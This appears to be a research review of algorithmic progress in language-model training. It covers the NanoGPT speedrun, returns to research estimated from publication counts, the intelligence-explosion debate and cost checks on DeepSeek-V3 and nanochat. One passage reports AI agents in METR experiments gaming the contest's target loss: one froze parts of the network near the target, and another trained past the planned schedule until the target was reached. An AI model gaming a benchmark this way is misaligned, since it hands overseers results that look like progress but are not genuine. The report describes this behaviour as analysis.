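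Whitfill also analysed the speedrun, and METR reports that he and Gundlach agree on a rate of about 1.6x to 1.7x per year in FLOP efficiency. Their overall totals since 2019 differ almost tenfold, though:

| | Gundlach | Whitfill |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in FLOP efficiency over seven years | About 30x | 27x to 41x |
| Other gains | About 2.5x | 17x to 26x |
| Total | About 75x | 707x |

The ranges for Whitfill follow from his total and yearly rate. His total is the speedup on fixed hardware, including gains from 16-bit arithmetic and FlashAttention, a faster way of calculating attention. Gundlach works from prices instead. Training the largest GPT-2 cost $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and Karpathy repeated it for $672 in 2024. Gundlach divides out a tenfold fall in the price of hardware and a threefold fall in FLOP, which leaves about 2.25x. He then combines this with the 1.1x from the contest.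 The 2019 run already used chips designed for 16-bit arithmetic, so his method probably counts some of Whitfill's software gains as hardware gains. He warns that his prices and FLOP counts could be off by a factor of four.

It is easy to quote the larger total for the wrong quantity. METR's July 2026 note describes a gain of around 700x as a fall in the computation needed, while its April note calls the 707x a speedup in time. Read as computation, 707x would mean 2.55x per year instead of about 1.65x. (Karpathy's own figure of 600x, which Willison (2026) quotes, is a fall in cost and includes cheaper hardware.)

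Gundlach notes that the speedrun rate of 1.61x a year is close to the 1.58x he derived from his group's retraining experiments, but the match is partly a coincidence. The two sources overlap only from 2019 to 2023, when the experiments give a total gain of 2.85x and the speedrun rate implies 6.77x. Both also exclude gains from better training data. Gundlach guesses that better data, and better use of it, added about 10x at this size, which would raise the yearly rate to about 2.2x. This guess relies on uncertain accounts of how OpenAI trained GPT-2 and on results from a single benchmark.

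### How Muon reached large models

Muon is the clearest case of a contest idea that proved useful elsewhere. Jordan had worked out many of its details in a similar contest for small image classifiers, but he lacked a fast way to turn a matrix of averaged gradients, UΣVᵀ, into UVᵀ. Muon does this at every step, and factoring the matrix exactly each time would be too slow. Jeremy Bernstein sent him a draft of a paper with Laker Newhouse that suggested an approximation using only matrix multiplication, which graphics chips do very quickly.

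Muon scales the table down and then applies the same formula five times. Its effect on each number σ in Σ is

$$\sigma \to 3.4445\,\sigma - 4.7750\,\sigma^3 + 2.0315\,\sigma^5.$$

A σ of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and 0.71. Larger values end up in roughly the same range. Jordan reports that the extra work takes less than 2% of the training time.

In October 2024, Muon cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, a speedup of 1.26x. Later tests against a well-tuned AdamW measured speedups of 1.1x to 1.4x. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, since this record has no published log and contestants soon made Muon faster.

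Later that month, Jordan scaled the whole recipe up to 1.5 billion parameters. The resulting model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's code. According to METR, the makers of two much larger models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, have since adopted Muon. Their choice is stronger evidence that Muon works at scale than any small test, because they risked an expensive training run on it. But Muon's first record accounts for only 1.26x of the contest's 31x speedup, so its success doesn't show that the rest would carry over to larger models.

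### Gains that belong to one size

Some of the contest's gains come from settings or tricks that suit only one size of model and one length of training. These gains don't change steadily with computation, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to. Jordan concedes that some methods are unlikely to scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network. His example is logit softcapping, which limits how extreme the model's raw scores for the next token can be. In January 2025, lowering that limit from 30 to 15 cut the record time by almost 5%.

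The available checks suggest that most of the gain survives a moderate increase in model size. When Jordan's scaled-up recipe was 2.5 times as cheap as Karpathy's code, the small version was 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast, although the two comparisons use different measures. In the contest's track for models with about 350 million parameters, Gundlach finds gains slightly smaller than those for the 124-million-parameter models. None of these tests used a model close to the size of a frontier model.

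Methods that would help in longer runs can also fail in the contest. By spring 2026, a record run took about 1,440 steps. djdumpling's team tried AdEMAMix, one of the two best optimizers in Semenov and colleagues' benchmark, but it failed because its slow running average covers tens of thousands of steps and had no time to become useful. Contest results therefore can't show whether an optimizer is good in general, and the total could be biased in either direction.

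### Noise, the target and failed attempts

The significance rule compares a new entry with the target loss, not with the previous record. If the old record's loss was well below 3.28, someone could set a new record by training for a few steps fewer, without improving anything. By 2026 there was little room for that. When djdumpling's team reran the existing record ten times, the average loss was 3.2794. With 30 fewer steps, it rose to 3.2832, too high to qualify.

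The team's successful change removes a redundant part of each attention layer's output. With this change, the model reached 3.2787 in 30 fewer steps, which is 0.0045 better than the old code at the same reduced number of steps. That difference is about ten times the standard error, so the improvement is clearly real, but the change saved only 0.7% of the time.

OpenAI's Parameter Golf, a related contest that scores loss under a fixed time limit, has a stricter rule. Its *record submissions* guide requires an entry to beat the current leader by at least 0.005 nats (the speedrun also measures loss in nats), with statistical evidence at p < 0.01. This margin makes false records rarer but also excludes small gains like those that make up most of the speedrun's recent progress.

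Noise matters more when people try many ideas. If a useless change has a 1% chance of passing the test, someone who tries 650 of them should expect six or seven false successes. Reruns catch many of these. Noise of this size also can't explain the 31x total speedup, which is hundreds of times larger than the gain from a typical late record.

A subtler problem is tuning to the exact target loss, which is 3.28. In experiments that METR published in July 2026, an AI agent froze part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. Another agent kept training past the planned end of the schedule and stopped as soon as the loss reached the target. The contest's maintainer said he would reject both changes as brittle, but a human judge has to notice such changes first.

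The list of records also omits failed attempts. Two leading contributors told METR that most of their time went into ideas that didn't work. One spent about 25 hours on a record that saved 0.7%, and 20 of those hours were mostly failed exploration. This omission makes progress look like it took less work than it did, though it doesn't make the measured speedup wrong.

### AI agents in the contest

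By April 2026, the official history credited four records to AI agents, each working with a human. METR rates the ideas behind all four as shallow or moderate, but doesn't find them very different from those behind recent human records. One agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

In its July experiments, METR gave six models budgets of up to $10,000 each. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, improved a March record by about 1.5% and 1%, as much as one or two typical human entries. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their code.

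Agents have done better on a separate track that counts training steps and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents used about 10,000 training runs to get the number of steps needed to reach the target down to 2,930, compared with a human record of 2,990. They did this by combining and tuning published ideas. When the researchers required new ideas, the agents couldn't improve on the baseline.

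People then retook the lead. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 later runs by 18 models. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, needed 2,726 steps and closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record, which implies a human record of about 2,600 steps. On the main track, Wang (2026) reported in June that an AI system from the company Recursive had cut the time from 79.7 seconds to 77.34, but that time isn't in Brunborg's later list of records.

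### From 40 seconds to 6.7

The fastest reported time is now 6.7 seconds. In *N-gram hinted language modeling*, Brunborg (2026) describes how he reached it in October, starting from a record of 39.9 seconds. The machine's processors, which had been mostly idle, build a table of the tokens that follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On a few test passages, including one from *Moby-Dick*, the loss fell from 3.4–4.6 to 0.03–0.19.

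If this time counts, the contest's total speedup rises to about 400x and its yearly rate to 12x. Neither figure is a good estimate of algorithmic progress in training language models. The lookup table does work that the network would otherwise have to do, and it draws on about 50 times as much text as the model trained on in early 2025. Counting only the network's FLOP also leaves out the compute used to build the table. Larger models memorize more rare text on their own, so the table's hints would probably help them less.

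The right end point for a comparable series is unclear. The 39.9-second record already included a table with 84.6 million rows, along with several other changes, and contestants had been using a smaller table of token pairs since the record stood at 99.3 seconds. Ending the series just before the 39.9-second record gives a final time of 67.56 seconds and a total speedup of 40x.

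## Measuring research productivity with publication counts

Measures of algorithmic progress show how fast gains arrive but not how much work they take. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, leading contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. If each gain takes more work than the last, progress stays on trend only while research effort keeps growing, so a forecaster needs to know how much progress a given amount of research produces. Most estimates of a field's research effort are based on publications because nobody records its total working hours. Illusory gains complicate these estimates because a paper with a false gain takes work to produce but adds nothing to progress.

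### The idea production function

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split the growth of a technology into two factors:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{research effort}$$

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort as the effective number of researchers, and productivity as the growth rate divided by that number. Its best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Keeping it going now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The growth rate stayed about the same, so each researcher now contributes less than an eighteenth as much to it. The same pattern of rising effort and falling productivity also appears in the paper's data on other industries, products and firms.

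The equation is true by definition, so it can't predict anything until someone adds an assumption about how productivity changes. The usual one is an idea production function that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

A is the level of the technology (here, the efficiency of algorithms), I is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 1, doubling the efficiency halves the subsequent growth from the same effort. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double growth, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. When λ is 1, θA^(−β) is the research productivity in Bloom and colleagues' equation.

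The ratio r = λ/β gives the returns to research. To see why, set λ to 1 and integrate the equation over time. A^β then grows in proportion to cumulative effort (apart from a starting value that soon becomes negligible), so doubling cumulative effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. There is also a shortcut. If efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, the right-hand side of the equation has to stay constant, which requires λ times the growth of effort to equal β times the growth of efficiency. Therefore

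$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_I},$$

where g_A and g_I are the two growth rates. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity in the US economy grew by 1.41% per year and research inputs by 5.15%. As Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, calculate, that makes r about 0.27, so a doubling of cumulative research raised productivity by only about 20%.

### Estimates for software

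In his dissertation, Tamay Besiroglu applied this approach to machine learning by comparing progress on 93 benchmarks with research effort, which he estimated from publications. Benchmarks are an imperfect measure of research output. Many have a maximum score, so progress on them must eventually slow even if research doesn't. Scores also rise when researchers use more computation. A later paper, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022), cites an estimate that computation explains 71% of the variation in performance on ImageNet. It uses 151 vision models from 2012 to 2021 and treats computation as an input to research, separate from researchers' skill.

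Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho instead use software efficiency as the measure of output. For each of four fields, they had one average growth rate, and they measured effort by using OpenAlex, a database of academic papers, to count the different authors who had published on the topic. They had much better data for the chess engine Stockfish. These included 255 measurements of its playing strength, which they converted into equivalent computing time, and a daily count of the tests its developers ran on proposed changes.

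| Field | Doubling time of efficiency | Measure of effort | Returns to research (r) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Stockfish | Full series | Tests | 0.83 | About 0.58 to 1.07 |

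(The interval for Stockfish is a conversion from its standard error of 0.15.)

In the simplest model, automated research would begin to speed itself up when r reaches 1. All four author-based medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers lies wholly above it, and the output figure for SAT solvers is hardly a measurement. Erdil and colleagues derived it by combining the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a statement by Fichte and colleagues that algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as hardware had.

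The intervals are also narrower than a single growth rate can justify. Erdil and colleagues started with a wide prior for r, with a 90% interval from 0.03 to 38, and updated it on one number per field. But they chose their other priors so that steady growth in both effort and efficiency was the typical case. This pulls the results toward what you would get by dividing one growth rate by the other. For computer vision, the two methods give almost the same answer, 1.44 and 1.45.

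Dividing one average growth rate by the other can be misleading. For Stockfish, the number of tests grew by 23% per year and the engine's efficiency by 55%, so division gives an r of 2.4, nearly three times the value from the full series. Division is reliable when growth has settled into a steady state or when λ is large, but for Stockfish λ was only 0.39. Nobody can tell whether the author-based estimates contain an error of the same size, because checking would take a series of measurements rather than one average. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the paper for general readers, gives the chess result the most weight for this reason.

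Even a long time series may not show that the measure of effort affects progress. In the US data, productivity and the number of researchers rose together so closely that 67 yearly figures give about as much information for estimating β and λ separately as three independent ones would. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect (p = 0.13). They could rule this out for Stockfish (p = 0.004), though interest in the project may have risen because it was going well. Author counts can't be tested this way because there is only one growth rate per field.

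### Papers as output and papers as effort

Some researchers use papers to measure what research produces. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, model the output of AI research as

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha},$$

where K is the stock of computing power, L the number of people in relevant jobs and A a productivity term. They set α to 0.20, based on the share of income that does not go to employees in American research organisations. Computing power doubles about every two years, and an exponent of 0.20 turns this into a doubling every ten years, which is how fast the numbers of papers and patents have grown.

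Any count of research output has to exclude illusory gains. If a method's advantage disappears when someone tunes the baseline, the paper hasn't improved the technology, although it may have other value. Douglas and Verstyuk also built an index of the best scores on 8,858 task-dataset combinations, and this index doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. Weak baselines distort it less than they distort a publication count, because a paper that beats only a weak baseline adds to the count without raising the best score, though a lucky random seed could still raise that score.

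Erdil and colleagues' estimates of r don't need this correction, because they measure output as an overall rate of progress and not as a sum of claimed gains.

When paper counts are used to measure research effort, papers that report illusory gains should often be included. An oil company that drills ten wells and strikes oil in one has paid for all ten, and leaving out the nine dry ones would make oil look far cheaper to find than it is. Similarly, if a researcher spends six months on a new optimizer that turns out to be no better than AdamW, that work belongs in the count whether the researcher reports the failure, never publishes it, or mistakes it for a success because the baseline was badly tuned.

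A paper doesn't belong in the count if its authors weren't really looking for an improvement. For example, someone might split one result across three papers to lengthen a list of publications, or have a language model write up a routine experiment.

Some cases are hard to classify. In document retrieval, where the best scores hardly improved for a decade, most authors were presumably sincere, but if they tested every idea against a weak baseline, they had little chance of noticing which ones worked. Whether their work should count probably depends on the forecast. It should count when predicting what the same community will achieve with more people, because the new people are likely to work in the same way. But including it would make the returns look too low in a forecast of what automated researchers could do if they tuned every baseline properly. Audits of weak baselines don't help much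 with this decision, since they measure how many reported gains failed, not how many authors were seriously looking for one.

### When a false share changes the result

Let N be the number of papers and s the share that comes from a real search for improvements, so that real effort is R = sN. Its growth rate is

$$g_R = g_N + \frac{1}{s}\frac{ds}{dt}.$$

If s is constant, the last term is zero and real effort grows exactly as fast as the number of papers, whether the share is 90% or 10%. A low share makes each paper look less productive, but it doesn't affect r, which depends only on growth rates. We therefore can't infer anything about a field's returns to research just from knowing that half of its papers are worthless.

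A change in the share s biases the estimated returns. Suppose s falls steadily from 50% to 25% over ten years. The last term is then ln(0.5)/10, or −0.069, so the paper count overstates the growth of effort by about 7 percentage points a year. This makes the returns look too low, because the same progress appears to have taken more effort. The table applies this hypothetical decline to the four author-based estimates, using the shortcut and continuous growth rates.

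| Field | Growth in authors per year | r from the shortcut | r if the real share halves every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 64% | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Reinforcement learning | 46% | 1.66 | 1.96 |
| SAT solvers | 8% | 4.17 | About 25 |
| Linear programming | 7% | 1.51 | About 30 |

The correction is modest in the two fast-growing fields, but it removes nearly all the growth in effort in the two slow-growing ones. Because r is calculated by dividing by that growth, a value close to zero gives absurd results, such as an r of 30 for linear programming. Author counts therefore can't give a usable estimate in a field that grows this slowly, unless someone knows how the mix of papers has changed.

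Inflated output pushes r the other way. In the computer vision case, efficiency appears to grow at a continuous rate of 0.92 per year. If the true rate were 0.82, a doubling time of 10.1 months instead of 9, the correct r would be 0.82/0.57, or about 1.45 again, and the two errors would cancel. This would happen if poor tuning made the earliest models waste about 2.7 times as much computation as the latest ones, and the excess disappeared over ten years. Direct tests have repeatedly found differences of 2 to 4x from tuning, so an error of this size is plausible. But the errors need not cancel in general, and a forecaster who corrects only one of them could end up further from the truth.

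### Secret research and AI-written papers

Publication counts leave out research that companies don't publish. When a company uses unpublished methods in models whose results outsiders can measure, the gains are included in output without counting the people who developed those methods as research effort. This makes the estimate of r too high if unpublished research is growing faster than published research, which it probably is. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's staff grew at a continuous rate of 0.85 per year between 2022 and 2025, or about 2.3x per year.

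In an invented example, public research makes up 80% of all effort and grows at 0.20 per year, while company research makes up the other 20% and grows at 0.85. Total effort grows at 0.33. A publication count would give 0.20, so the estimate of r would be 1.65 times too high.

Counting only company staff has the opposite fault, because companies also use ideas from universities and from other parts of AI. Transformers, for instance, contain residual connections, shortcuts between layers that owe a lot to earlier work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think that academic effort grows more slowly than company effort, so including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise r. But they also mention that outside ideas may matter less because nobody has tested them at the scale of the largest models.

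AI-written papers could make publication counts a less reliable measure of research productivity. A language model can write up a routine experiment much faster than a person can, so the number of papers can grow even if the amount of research doesn't.

If the number of papers doubles in two years, its continuous growth rate is 0.35 a year. If real effort stays constant and all the additional papers involved no search, the count overstates the growth of effort by 0.35 a year, five times as much as in the example of the falling share. In a field where efficiency triples every year, a rate of 1.10, and real effort grows at 0.55, the true r is 2. Overstating the growth of effort by 0.35 would lower the estimate to 1.2.

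The distortion would probably be smaller in practice, since some of the extra papers would report serious work. Some might also describe searches by AI systems, like the agents in the speedrun's optimizer track. Those searches are real effort, but papers about them are a poor guide to the number of people involved. Counting authors, as Erdil and colleagues did, reduces the distortion somewhat, because a person who writes six papers instead of two still counts once.

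A change in publishing rules could also change the publication count even if the amount of research stays the same. Erdil and colleagues warn about a similar problem with patent counts, which can shift when the law changes.

### Other measures of effort

| Measure | Failed attempts included? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Only published ones | Sensitive to AI writing and publishing habits |
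| Authors | Partly | An occasional author counts as much as a full-time researcher |
| Company staff | Yes | Leaves out universities and other companies |
| Spending divided by wages | Yes | Depends on choosing the right wage |
| Computation for experiments | Yes | Companies rarely disclose it |
| Tests of proposed changes | Yes | Few projects keep such a record |

The Stockfish tests are the closest thing to a full list of failed attempts, because the developers' testing system logs a proposed change whether it helps or not. But the amount of work per test varies, and the number of tests doesn't measure how long someone thought about a change before submitting it.

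Bloom and colleagues measured research effort in the US economy by dividing spending on intellectual property by researchers' pay. Without this adjustment, a company that doubled its salaries without hiring anyone would appear to have doubled its research effort. They approximated researchers' pay with the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, though a graduate in 1949 was a very different kind of worker from one in 2015. New researchers may also be less productive than those already in the field, so even a correct headcount could overstate the growth of effort.

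How broadly one defines the field can matter as much as the choice of measure. For chess engines, one could count only the few people who work on the best engines, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. A narrow group usually starts small and grows faster, which gives a lower r for the same progress.

The biggest omission in all the counts of people is computation for experiments. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson estimated that a company doing research with deep learning would devote about five times as large a share of its spending to equipment as American science and engineering research does. (Their measure of researchers' skill comes from a neural network that predicts publication outcomes, so it could reward people who are good at publishing inflated gains.)

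Ho and Whitfill tried to include computation by using OpenAI's figures. Staff grew at a continuous rate of 0.85 per year and spending on computation at 1.3, while they took the efficiency of training to grow at 1.1. They weighted computation by its share of the research budget. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computation for research, which makes the share 59%. A broader calculation that includes employees' shares in the company gives about 75%, so they used 0.67. The result is

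$$r = \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96.$$

With staff as the only measure of effort, r would be 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3, so whether the estimate is above or below 1 depends on whether computation counts as an input. The numbers come from a single company over about three years, and the method assumes steady progress, so 0.96 is not really distinguishable from 1.3. But when computation grows faster than staff, leaving it out clearly raises the estimate, because it credits the staff with progress that the extra experiments made possible.

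### Whether automated research would speed itself up

All this matters most in the debate over a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software does research faster, and progress accelerates without any new hardware. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers c. If doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the amount of research those computers can do, effort is I = cA, and the idea production function becomes

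$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

If λ is larger than β (r > 1), each improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each improvement lowers the growth rate and progress gradually slows.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) judge that the existing evidence, which they call preliminary, is consistent with an intelligence explosion. Their coauthors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. For r, the returns to research, they rely on Ho and Whitfill, who counted papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language processing and got central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and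 a half.

The problems with counting papers also affect that conclusion. A falling share of serious papers would mean that the true r is higher than 1.2 to 1.9, while fast-growing secret research would mean it is lower. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

Computation could change the answer by much more. In the simplest formula that needs both inputs, research effort is K^ε L^(1−ε), where K is computation for experiments, L is labour and ε is the weight on computation. Once AI systems supply the labour and K stops growing, effort rises only as A^(1−ε), and the condition for an explosion becomes

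$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r > 1.$$

With Ho and Whitfill's ε of about two-thirds, r would have to exceed 3, and the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall well short. Of the fields in Erdil and colleagues' survey, only SAT solvers would still pass, and their estimate relies on an output figure that was largely an assumption. But with the weight of 0.20 that Douglas and Verstyuk took from American research organisations in general, r would only have to exceed 1.25, and most of the range would pass. The higher weight seems more accurate for companies that train large models, since it comes from the budget of one such company. However, a budget share only indirectly measures how much research would suffer without more computation.

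Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined whether labour can replace computation in AI research. If small experiments are enough, the data suggest that labour is a good substitute. If experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the two inputs are strong complements, and extra AI researchers would soon be waiting for available computers. Chan and colleagues accept that an intelligence explosion looks impossible in the second case, but reply that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and that more research might improve those predictions.

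A related objection is that the historical estimates credit researchers with gains that came from scaling. Epoch AI notes that much of the measured progress may come from using a few scale-dependent changes with ever larger budgets. In Gundlach and colleagues' example, a growing budget alone produces apparent progress of 63% per year against an LSTM, a continuous rate of 0.49. If growing budgets also contributed 0.49 of the 1.1 in the OpenAI calculation, research would account for only 0.61, and r would fall from 0.96 to about 0.53. The 0.49 comes from an extrapolation and a different period, so this shows only how large the effect could be. But the objection is strong for an explosion driven by software alone, because the training budget would stay fixed and this part of the growth would stop.

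The estimates also measure a somewhat different kind of efficiency from the one needed here. The number of AI researchers that a stock of computers can run depends on the computation needed to run a model, while the computer vision data describe the computation needed to train one, and the reinforcement learning data describe how much experience a system needs. Training efficiency can substitute for the efficiency of running a model only if the amount of useful research rises in proportion to the computation used to train the AI researchers.

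More copies of a model may add little to research if the model can't do some of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* builds this into the threshold. In its model, research capacity grows at the slower of two rates, the rate at which efficiency adds AI labour and the rate at which AI takes over tasks that only humans could do. Returns estimated from efficiency alone would then be too optimistic whenever the second rate is slower. Ho and Whitfill point out that even unlimited copies of GPT-2 would hardly speed up research. They add that greater intelligence could also contribute far more than a larger headcount, which would raise the returns.

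Better publication counts won't resolve most of these problems. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computation and measuring how much they discover, which would show directly how far labour can replace computation. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. These reports would also cover failed experiments that are never published.

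## Checking a developer's claim of a training-efficiency breakthrough

Companies rarely publish the experiments behind their models, so outsiders usually learn of a gain in training efficiency from the developer's own announcement. Wen and colleagues retuned the baseline to check claims about optimizers, but outsiders can't do that when the experiments are unpublished. However, developers often publish a few numbers about the training run, and simple arithmetic on them can rule out some interpretations of the claim.

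The first thing to check is what the company counted. The reported cost may cover only the final training run, or it may also include the research that led to it. A saving in money, unlike one in FLOP, includes the effect of cheaper chips. A company that compares a new model with its own previous one may be using a weak baseline, because the previous model may have been behind its rivals when it came out.

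The best-known case is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek put the cost of training it at about $5.6 million, and many people compared this with the billions that American companies were spending. A month later, when DeepSeek released a reasoning model built on V3, Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%.

### Six times parameters times tokens

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion on each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule needs the active parameters, because the others do no arithmetic on that token:

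$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

DeepSeek also reports 2.788 million hours of use on Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls. Dividing the computation by the time gives the speed of each chip:

$$\frac{3.3 \times 10^{24}}{2.788 \times 10^{6} \times 3600} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{14}\ \text{FLOP per second}$$

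The H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 9.9 × 10^14, so the run achieved a third of the peak. This share is called utilisation. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collected published values for large training runs from 2019 to 2025, and they range from 30% to 55%. DeepSeek's numbers are therefore ordinary. (DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which has twice the peak speed, so its utilisation was even lower by that standard.)

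The check catches large errors. For example, using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would give a speed three times the chip's 8-bit peak, which is impossible. Smaller errors could go unnoticed, because at 55% utilisation the same chip hours would have been enough for about 25 trillion tokens. Dario Amodei points out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that outsiders can verify the size of the model but not the number of tokens. They can't verify the chip hours either, so the calculation shows only that DeepSeek's figures for the two are consistent.

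The rule is also approximate. Nanochat, a small open model, has about 730 million parameters that take part in the arithmetic and trained on 8.8 billion tokens, so the rule gives 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP. The training code logged 4.3 × 10^19, or 13% more, probably because the rule leaves out part of the attention calculation.

### What the 5.6 million dollars left out

DeepSeek calculated its $5.6 million figure by multiplying its chip hours by a hypothetical rent of $2 per hour. At $3, the price nanochat's developer uses for an H100, the same run would cost $8.4 million. Heise's *DeepSeek* and Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* both point out that the company says plainly that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, so the mistake was mostly in how other people used the number.

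The excluded costs were probably much larger than the cost of the final run. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips in about 57 days. Amodei cites reports, which he can't confirm, that the company had 50,000 chips of that generation, worth about $1 billion. If all of them ran for a year, the final run would account for 0.6% of their time, though many would have been serving users rather than doing research. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) adds that DeepSeek had an older cluster of 10,000 A100 chips, and suggests that its efficiency gains may be partly due to this earlier access. If DeepSeek trained on the outputs of other companies' models, as some reports alleged, its figure also excludes the computation used to develop those models.

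The cost of the final training run is still the right measure of algorithmic progress, as long as it is compared with the cost of another final run. Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, makes that comparison. Writing in January 2025, he says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained 9 to 12 months earlier for "a few $10M's". If costs fall about 4x per year, a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost 3 to 4 times less. He judges DeepSeek's V3 to be worse than Sonnet, a difference he equates to about 2x in cost, so a cost 8 times lower would be normal. He concludes that DeepSeek was on trend at best.

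Eight times $5.6 million is $45 million, so V3 beat Amodei's trend only if Sonnet cost more than that. At 3x per year the threshold would be about $30 million, and Sonnet's cost of "a few $10M's" could be above or below it. Amodei had reasons to play down the result, since he runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter export controls in the same essay. His argument rebuts the comparison with billions, but it doesn't establish whether V3 was somewhat ahead of the trend or behind it.

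### From $43,000 to $73

Training costs can fall because of cheaper hardware, higher utilisation, better data or better algorithms. The cost of matching GPT-2 is a good case for separating these causes, because the code, data and logs for the newer model, nanochat, are public. OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for 168 hours, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per device-hour. Karpathy (2026) reports in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* that in January 2026 nanochat beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a set of 22 benchmarks, after about three hours of training on eight H100s. That run cost $73, so the cost fell by a factor of about 590, or 2.5 per year.

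nanochat's *Leaderboard* gives the run's computation as 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP in 10,949 seconds, which means that each chip ran at half its 16-bit peak. The GPT-2 side is less certain, because OpenAI didn't publish how many times the model went through its training text. Gundlach assumes 10 passes, or 100 billion tokens. He also quotes a database entry from Epoch AI that uses 20 passes and mentions other papers' figures of 12, 20 and 100.

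The arithmetic check rules out the highest of these assumptions, a hundred passes, which would have taken 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Even at their peak speed of 420 trillion operations per second each, 32 devices could do at most 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP in a week. The next table splits the 590x under the two middle assumptions and compares the results with Byrnes's rough guess.

| Source of the saving | GPT-2 made 10 passes | GPT-2 made 20 passes | Byrnes's guess |
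|---|---|---|---|
| More peak computation per dollar | 6.3x | 6.3x | 6x |
| Higher utilisation and similar software gains | 4.5x | 2.1x | 2.5x |
| Fewer FLOP, from algorithms and data | 21x | 44x | 40x (5x and 8x) |
| Total | 590x | 590x | 600x |

Over seven years, FLOP fell by 1.5x to 1.7x per year, while cost fell by 2.5x per year. An outsider who read the headline number as algorithmic progress would greatly overestimate that progress, even though every figure in the announcement was accurate.

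For Karpathy's earlier $672 replication, Gundlach attributes about 10x to hardware and only 2.25x to utilisation. But his peak speed for the H100 is twice the one used here. In 16-bit arithmetic, the chip reaches that higher speed only if half of the weights are zero, unlike in ordinary training. With the lower speed, the hardware gain is about 5.5x and the remainder about 4.5x. He had rejected the figure of 20 passes because it implied that utilisation had fallen, but after this correction it implies a utilisation gain of about 2x, which is plausible.

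The FLOP count doesn't show how much of the saving came from algorithms and how much from data. Byrnes guesses that algorithms contributed 5x, which is only 1.26x per year, and data 8x. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat was trained on pages chosen for their educational content, and CORE tests knowledge and reasoning. Gundlach thinks that better text accounts for only 2x to 4x at a fixed amount of data, and that OpenAI also lost a lot of efficiency by repeating a small dataset many times. If he is right, part of the saving comes from GPT-2 being a weak baseline.

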